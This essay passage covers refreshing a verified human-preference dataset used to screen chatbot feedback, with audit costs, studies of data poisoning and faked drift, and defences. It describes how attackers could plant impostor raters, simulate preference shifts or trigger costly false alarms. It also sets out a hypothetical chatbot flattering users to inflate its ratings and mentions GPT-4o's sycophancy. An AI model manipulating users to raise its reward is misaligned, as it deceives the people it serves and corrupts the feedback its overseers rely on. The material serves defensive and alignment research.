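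The IRS, the US tax agency, does something similar. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA, explains that the IRS conducts research audits meant to give a statistically valid picture of taxpayers' compliance. The results help the IRS update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits. The research audits also place a significant burden on the people chosen, even those who have paid everything they owe (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024).

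A developer cannot copy Stripe exactly, because letting a suspicious vote through does not show whether the voter was honest, while Stripe may later learn whether a suspicious payment it let through was fraudulent. The audit sample must therefore consist of verified raters, chosen at random from current users and asked to judge some of the anchor's comparisons. The developer must not remove any of them based on how well they agree with the anchor.

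The audit sample can be small. Suppose that individual match rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points after half the raters have changed their preferences. The average for 20 audited raters then has a standard error of 3.8 points. A fall from 80% to 65% is about four times that, so the audit would very probably reveal a change that didn't show in the data from hundreds of accepted raters.

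Detecting smaller shifts takes more raters. If match rates have a standard deviation of 12 points when preferences are stable, 100 raters give a standard error of 1.2 points. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. A monthly audit that triggers a refresh whenever the average match rate falls by two standard errors has about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a limit of three standard errors, or 3.6 points, the chance is under 2%, but the developer will take longer to notice a slow drift.

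An audit with 100 raters would cost about $3,600, based on the earlier budget's figure of about $36 per rater without the expert review and refitting. Under random-walk drift, a perfect trigger would save less than $1,900 a month compared with the best schedule, so a monthly audit of this size would cost more than it could save. A quarterly audit would cost an average of about $1,200 a month, and its answers could also go into the next anchor.

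For these figures, a fixed schedule makes sense, with small audits to catch large, unexpected shifts. If an audit finds one, the developer would bring the next refresh forward. A rise in the filter's rejection rate could prompt an extra audit, but the developer should wait for its result before refreshing, because attackers can also raise the rejection rate. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with extra retrainings in this way, but leaves testing the combination to future work.

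### Fast and slow topics

One interval is unlikely to suit every comparison in an anchor. No published study appears to measure drift rates for different kinds of chatbot preference, so the intervals below use rates borrowed from evidence discussed earlier. K is still $20,000, L is still $2,000, and drift is assumed to be steady.

| Drift per month | Source of the rate | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
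| 1.71 points | Rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena | 1.7 months |
| 0.5 points | Assumption in the main example | 3.9 months |
| 0.25 points | Margin of error for the trend in Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner in 2024 | 6.2 months |
| 0.02 points | Average individual change in long-running social surveys | 33 months |

Judgements about whether a reply is good enough may therefore need checking every couple of months, while choices between two styles could wait about half a year. The 33-month interval for settled attitudes is the least reliable, because it is based only on how often people change their minds. In the earlier example of user turnover, the share who preferred the blunt reply rose by ten points in a year even though nobody changed their mind. At that rate, the best interval is 2.8 months, however stable each person's attitudes are.

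A developer can also save money by refreshing slow-moving topics in the same round as fast-moving ones. Once it has recruited and verified 500 people to judge the fast-moving comparisons, asking them a few more questions adds relatively little to the cost. If including a slow topic costs an eighth as much as refreshing it separately, the best interval for that topic falls from 33 months to about 17. A developer that refreshes the fast-moving comparisons every four months could then include the slow ones in every fourth round.

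Between those rounds, the audits should still cover some slow topics. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) similarly divides a limited number of labels between areas where drift is suspected and areas that have not been checked recently. An audit of 50 comparisons might take 35 from topics where users have started to disagree with the anchor and 15 from those unchecked the longest.

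## Manipulation through the refresh and changes caused by influence

A refresh replaces the trusted preference data that a developer uses to judge all other feedback, so it gives attackers a chance to influence that data. They can try to get false answers into the new data, or fake a change in preferences so that the developer refreshes at the wrong time. Even without an attacker, the chatbot may have changed what its users prefer, and the new data will include that change.

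### False answers in the trusted set

Many defences against poisoning need some data that is known to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) mixed poisoned examples into this data and measured how well five such defences still worked.

| Defence and measure | Poisoned examples in the clean set | Result with a clean set | Result with a contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
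| Frequency detector: poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: score for telling poisoned models from sound ones | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| I-BAU: attacks that still succeed | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse: attacks that still succeed | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

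The first three defences lost most of their effectiveness at about 1% contamination. A single bad image among 100 made the frequency detector much worse than guessing. Neural Cleanse and MW-Net were more robust. According to the paper's abstract, all five defences fail with less than 1% contamination, but the contamination was 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net.

An anchor that records the share of people who prefer each reply should be less fragile than one that records only the majority's answer. Suppose that 30% of honest users would give the panicking presenter the blunt reply, and that five of the 500 panel members are impostors who all vote for it. The measured share rises to 30.7%, a change of about a third of the standard error. But when opinion is almost evenly divided, a few impostors can reverse the majority's answer. If 252 members prefer one reply and 248 the other, replacing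 five of the 252 with impostors who vote the other way is enough. A screening rule would then count honest agreement with the true majority as a mistake.

Inspecting answers one by one would not reliably catch the impostors. People in the *META-SIFT* study were good at spotting mislabeled images, although they still missed many. They did little better than chance when the attacker had slightly altered the image and left the label correct. A false preference vote is also hard to spot, because either choice could be honest.

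Zeng and colleagues propose finding clean data automatically by splitting a dataset so that a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other. They assume that poisoned examples follow a different pattern from clean ones. In their tests, the method selected sets with no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks. With preference data, however, it might only separate old preferences from new ones, since honest people who have changed their minds also follow a different pattern.

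### Using confirmed bad examples

A developer who investigates suspicious accounts will confirm that some are fake. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should keep and use these confirmed bad examples, which show what the attack looks like. A defence built only on clean examples lacks this information, so it has to treat anything unusual as suspect.

SAGE needs very few of either. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs used to test FLTrust, the verified set had 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a different dataset places similar images close together. SAGE then gives each unverified image a score:

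score = Σ exp(τ · similarity to verified image j) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · similarity to verified image j)

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if its score is 0.5 or higher. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example carries about 13.5 times the weight of a clean one, so the score is 0.57 and SAGE would remove the image even though the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones.

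Han and colleagues hid 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in tests of three attacks that each aimed to make a model misclassify one chosen image. These attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. SAGE was less effective against four attacks that used a hidden trigger, reducing their success rates from about 90% to between 13% and 46%.

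Clean images made up 35% to 51% of what SAGE removed, but SAGE removed only about 0.5% to 1% of all the clean images. The number depended heavily on which clean examples the researchers had verified. In a separate comparison, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified ones covered every class equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers picked them at random. This suggests that an anchor should contain people with each of the main tastes among current users, including newcomers, because honest people who resemble nobody in the verified set are the most likely to be rejected.

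Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poisoned image gets into the clean examples, or when an attacker adapts to SAGE. They also did not test preference data, where a known false vote can look the same as an honest one. Confirmed fake accounts could still help if they share another trait, such as their creation date.

### Faking a change of preference

In machine learning, concept drift is change over time in the data a model handles. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish valid drift, a real change in the source of the data, from adversarial drift, which an attacker simulates by injecting false data. Adversarial drift can make a system adapt when the source hasn't changed. If the attacker injects the false data during a real change, it can slow or cancel the system's adaptation.

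The attacker may add isolated false examples, such as scattered votes for a chatbot's bad replies, or a group that forms a consistent pattern, such as many accounts steadily voting for blunt replies. Filters for unusual data may catch the isolated examples, but a consistent pattern looks like a new trend.

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector from a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. When new batches become harder to reconstruct, the data has probably changed. They protected the detector by limiting how much extreme examples influence what the network learns and by switching off inputs that appear corrupted.

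They compared the new detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, in which they planted the attacks themselves. Some attacks changed the labels of up to 25% of the examples. Others inserted up to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each, at most 2.5% of any stream. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. The false patterns did more damage to the older detectors, and with enough of them, the models that relied on those detectors did worse than random guessing.

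These results depend on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that a real change becomes more common as the stream continues, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. A patient attacker with enough accounts could keep up a false trend for months. The earlier argument about indistinguishable populations implies that no one could then detect the attack from the votes alone.

### Selection and wasted budgets

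An attacker can also exploit the way a system chooses which data to check. Malware detectors become outdated as malware changes, so some security systems pick out the files least like their training data, have analysts inspect them and retrain on them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested whether an attacker could poison this process. When the attacker only had to fool the program that classifies files, 74% to nearly 100% of the malicious files passed as harmless, depending on the dataset and type of attack.

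The attack worked even though the researchers assumed that every file added for retraining had the correct label, so checking labels is not enough if an attacker can influence which examples the system selects. The attack was less predictable when the malicious files also had to avoid being flagged as unusual. Against detectors built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the success rate, since the additions could push the attacker's files further from typical harmless ones and make them stand out. Yang and colleagues also assumed that all the files added for retraining came from the attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work with a more realistic mixture of files.

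The same weakness affects a developer who re-asks the comparisons on which untrusted users disagree most with the anchor. The verified raters' answers would still be honest, but attackers could influence which questions the raters received. In the earlier example, 35 of the audit's 50 comparisons came from topics where disagreement had risen. Attackers could fill those 35 places by increasing disagreement on unimportant topics, leaving 15 comparisons that might reveal a real change elsewhere.

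False alarms also cost money. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that even when an expert correctly identifies a false example, the time and money spent checking it are lost. False alarms are also easy to trigger. If a filter normally rejects 60 of 1,000 raters, adding 100 fake accounts that deliberately fail the test raises the rejection rate from 6% to 14.5%. At the costs used earlier, six such alarms a year would cost a developer $120,000 if each led to a full refresh, or $21,600 if each led to an audit of 100 verified raters.

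Limiting extra audits, for example to one per quarter, would cap the loss. Attackers could then use up the quarter's audit just before a real change, but the next scheduled refresh would still measure that change. This is another reason for a fixed schedule, since fake votes cannot change its dates. False alarms also should not affect the assumed drift rate. If the developer estimated that rate from unverified votes, a faked trend would widen the tolerance that grows with an anchor's age and let in more false feedback later.

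### Safeguards when replacing an anchor

The four studies above tested detectors, the coverage of the verified set, and verified bad examples, but not the three precautions below. The figures are illustrative.

The first is to recruit the panel independently of the feedback it will check. Suppose a service has a million accounts and an attacker controls 1,000 of them. If the developer advertises for volunteers, 5,000 honest users and all 1,000 fake accounts might respond. A panel of 500 drawn at random from them would include about 83 fakes. If the developer instead invites accounts at random, and 10% of honest users accept but every fake account does, a panel of 500 would include about five. Identity checks would then need to catch far fewer fakes. Independence also matters for SAGE, because Han and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which examples the defender will verify,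 and make no claims about one who does.

The developer can also keep some members from the old anchor in the new one. Suppose half of a 500-person panel continues and 25 of the 250 recruits are impostors who vote for the blunt reply. About 37% of the recruits would choose it, compared with 30% of the continuing members. This gap is less than two standard errors, so the developer would need to combine several comparisons to detect the impostors. As with any refreshment sample, the developer should compare only people who joined the service at about the same time. A rolling window also gives some protection. In a five-month window, one month's recruits make up a fifth of the anchor, so if a tenth of them are impostors, only 2% of the anchor is false.

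Finally, the developer should keep every old version of the anchor. An attacker who shifts the anchor by 1.5 points at each refresh could go unnoticed, because that change is well within the sampling error. After five refreshes, the shift would total 7.5 points. With fresh samples of 500 people, two standard errors are 6.3 points, so a comparison with the first version would reveal the shift even though comparisons with the previous version did not. Honest drift can build up in the same way, so the result would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack. If the investigation found impostors, the developer could return to an earlier version while it recruited again.

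### When the chatbot changes its users

Suppose all these checks work. The panel members are real and attentive, they represent current users, and three waves of answers show a lasting change. The developer then knows that preferences have changed, but the chatbot may have caused the change.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two studies in which AI changed people's views. In a randomised experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. In the other study, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome the second change, so influence alone does not make a new preference worthless.

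A chatbot's influence on its users' preferences can reinforce itself. Suppose that 30% of users prefer blunt replies, but the chatbot's replies are always warm, and each quarter 5% of those who still prefer blunt replies get used to warmth and come to prefer it. After a year, 24.4% of users prefer bluntness. A new anchor would record this fall correctly, and training on it would favor bluntness even less.

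The developer could measure this effect by giving a random group of users a version with a different balance of tones. With 500 verified people in each group, a difference of 5.6 points is about two standard errors. The experiment could show that the chatbot caused the change, but the developer would still have to decide whether to follow that change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual framework, a system chooses a series of actions to maximise a fixed reward, but in theirs the person's preferences can change along the way and the system's actions can affect how they change. They show that a system trained as if preferences were fixed may be rewarded for influencing people in ways they do not want.

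Suppose that for three months a chatbot can either answer plainly, which doesn't change users' tastes, or flatter users until they come to enjoy it. Users rate plain answers 6 out of 10 every month. They rate flattery 3 in the first month, 7 in the second and 9 in the third.

| How the developer scores the chatbot | Plain answers | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the start, over three months | 18 | 9 |
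| By their preferences in each month | 18 | 19 |
| By their preferences at the end, applied to all three months | 18 | 27 |
| By their preferences in the first month only | 6 | 3 |

Flattery scores highest by the second and third standards only because it changes the people who do the scoring. The last row shows why a shorter planning horizon can help, since a system that plans one month ahead gains nothing from a change that raises its score only later. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps only partly. Scoring by the original preferences would also penalize a tutor who gradually teaches someone to enjoy a difficult subject. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

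### Which preferences to follow

*Moral Change or Noise?* raises the same question about the participants in the kidney study. If their moral preferences change, a system could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, some combination, or neither. The researchers argue that it should follow only legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection. They recommend asking people for their reasons, since choices alone cannot show which changes are legitimate.

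Waiting may also be the right response. Some participants kept weighing many features and answering inconsistently. If they had not yet formed a settled preference, the researchers suggest asking them about more cases and following the preferences they eventually form. If they wanted to consider each case in detail, the system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

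Developers have good reason to follow current preferences. People who use a chatbot today have to live with its answers, and some never held the older preferences because they joined later. Earlier chatbots, advertising and other people also influenced the older preferences. A developer who rejects a change because something caused it would have to reject nearly every change or decide alone which causes are acceptable.

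Tomašev and colleagues add an argument about delay. They simulate 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant that keeps a model of its user's values. The best values for the surrounding society move over time, and people learn to follow them, but each assistant pulls its user back towards the values it has stored. If society moves at a steady speed, the mathematical version of the model gives the user's eventual lag as

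lag in time steps = (α + λ) / (λ · w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from society. With the paper's default values (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps. In the simulations, recovery from a sudden change took much longer when the pull was strong and updating was slow. Users also kept relying on their assistants while both fell behind, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them.

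The simulation shows how an outdated record of values could slow people's adaptation, but it cannot show that they ought to adapt. It assumes that each environment has a best set of values, so adapting is beneficial by construction. If a society became crueller, quick adaptation would still count as a success in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

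The case for keeping earlier preferences is strongest when the system itself caused the change. A chatbot that follows every preference it creates can improve its score by changing its users instead of helping them. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a warning, since users' honest votes may have helped to produce it. Earlier preferences predate the influence and may be closer to what people would want after thinking about it, although someone can reflect and still prefer the new behaviour.

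Tomašev and colleagues discuss two philosophers who argue against treating a person's values at any one moment as final. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they could not have understood beforehand, so holding people to their current values may keep them from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should make decisions using a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. A developer who adopted Pettigrew's approach would still have to choose the weights.

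The developer can use an anchor to judge whether feedback is honest and to decide how the chatbot should behave, and it can treat these two uses differently. To judge honesty, it needs to know what people prefer now, whatever caused the preference. If the share of verified users who prefer a flattering reply has risen from 30% to 45%, a batch of votes with 45% for flattery is no sign of an attack, and rejecting it as false would be a mistake. The developer can accept those votes as honest and still choose not to make the chatbot more flattering. It could tell users about that choice, show verified raters their earlier and current answers, and ask which they would rather the chatbot followed. If the developer rejects the votes because its anchor is out of date, it makes the same choice without knowing that users' preferences have changed.
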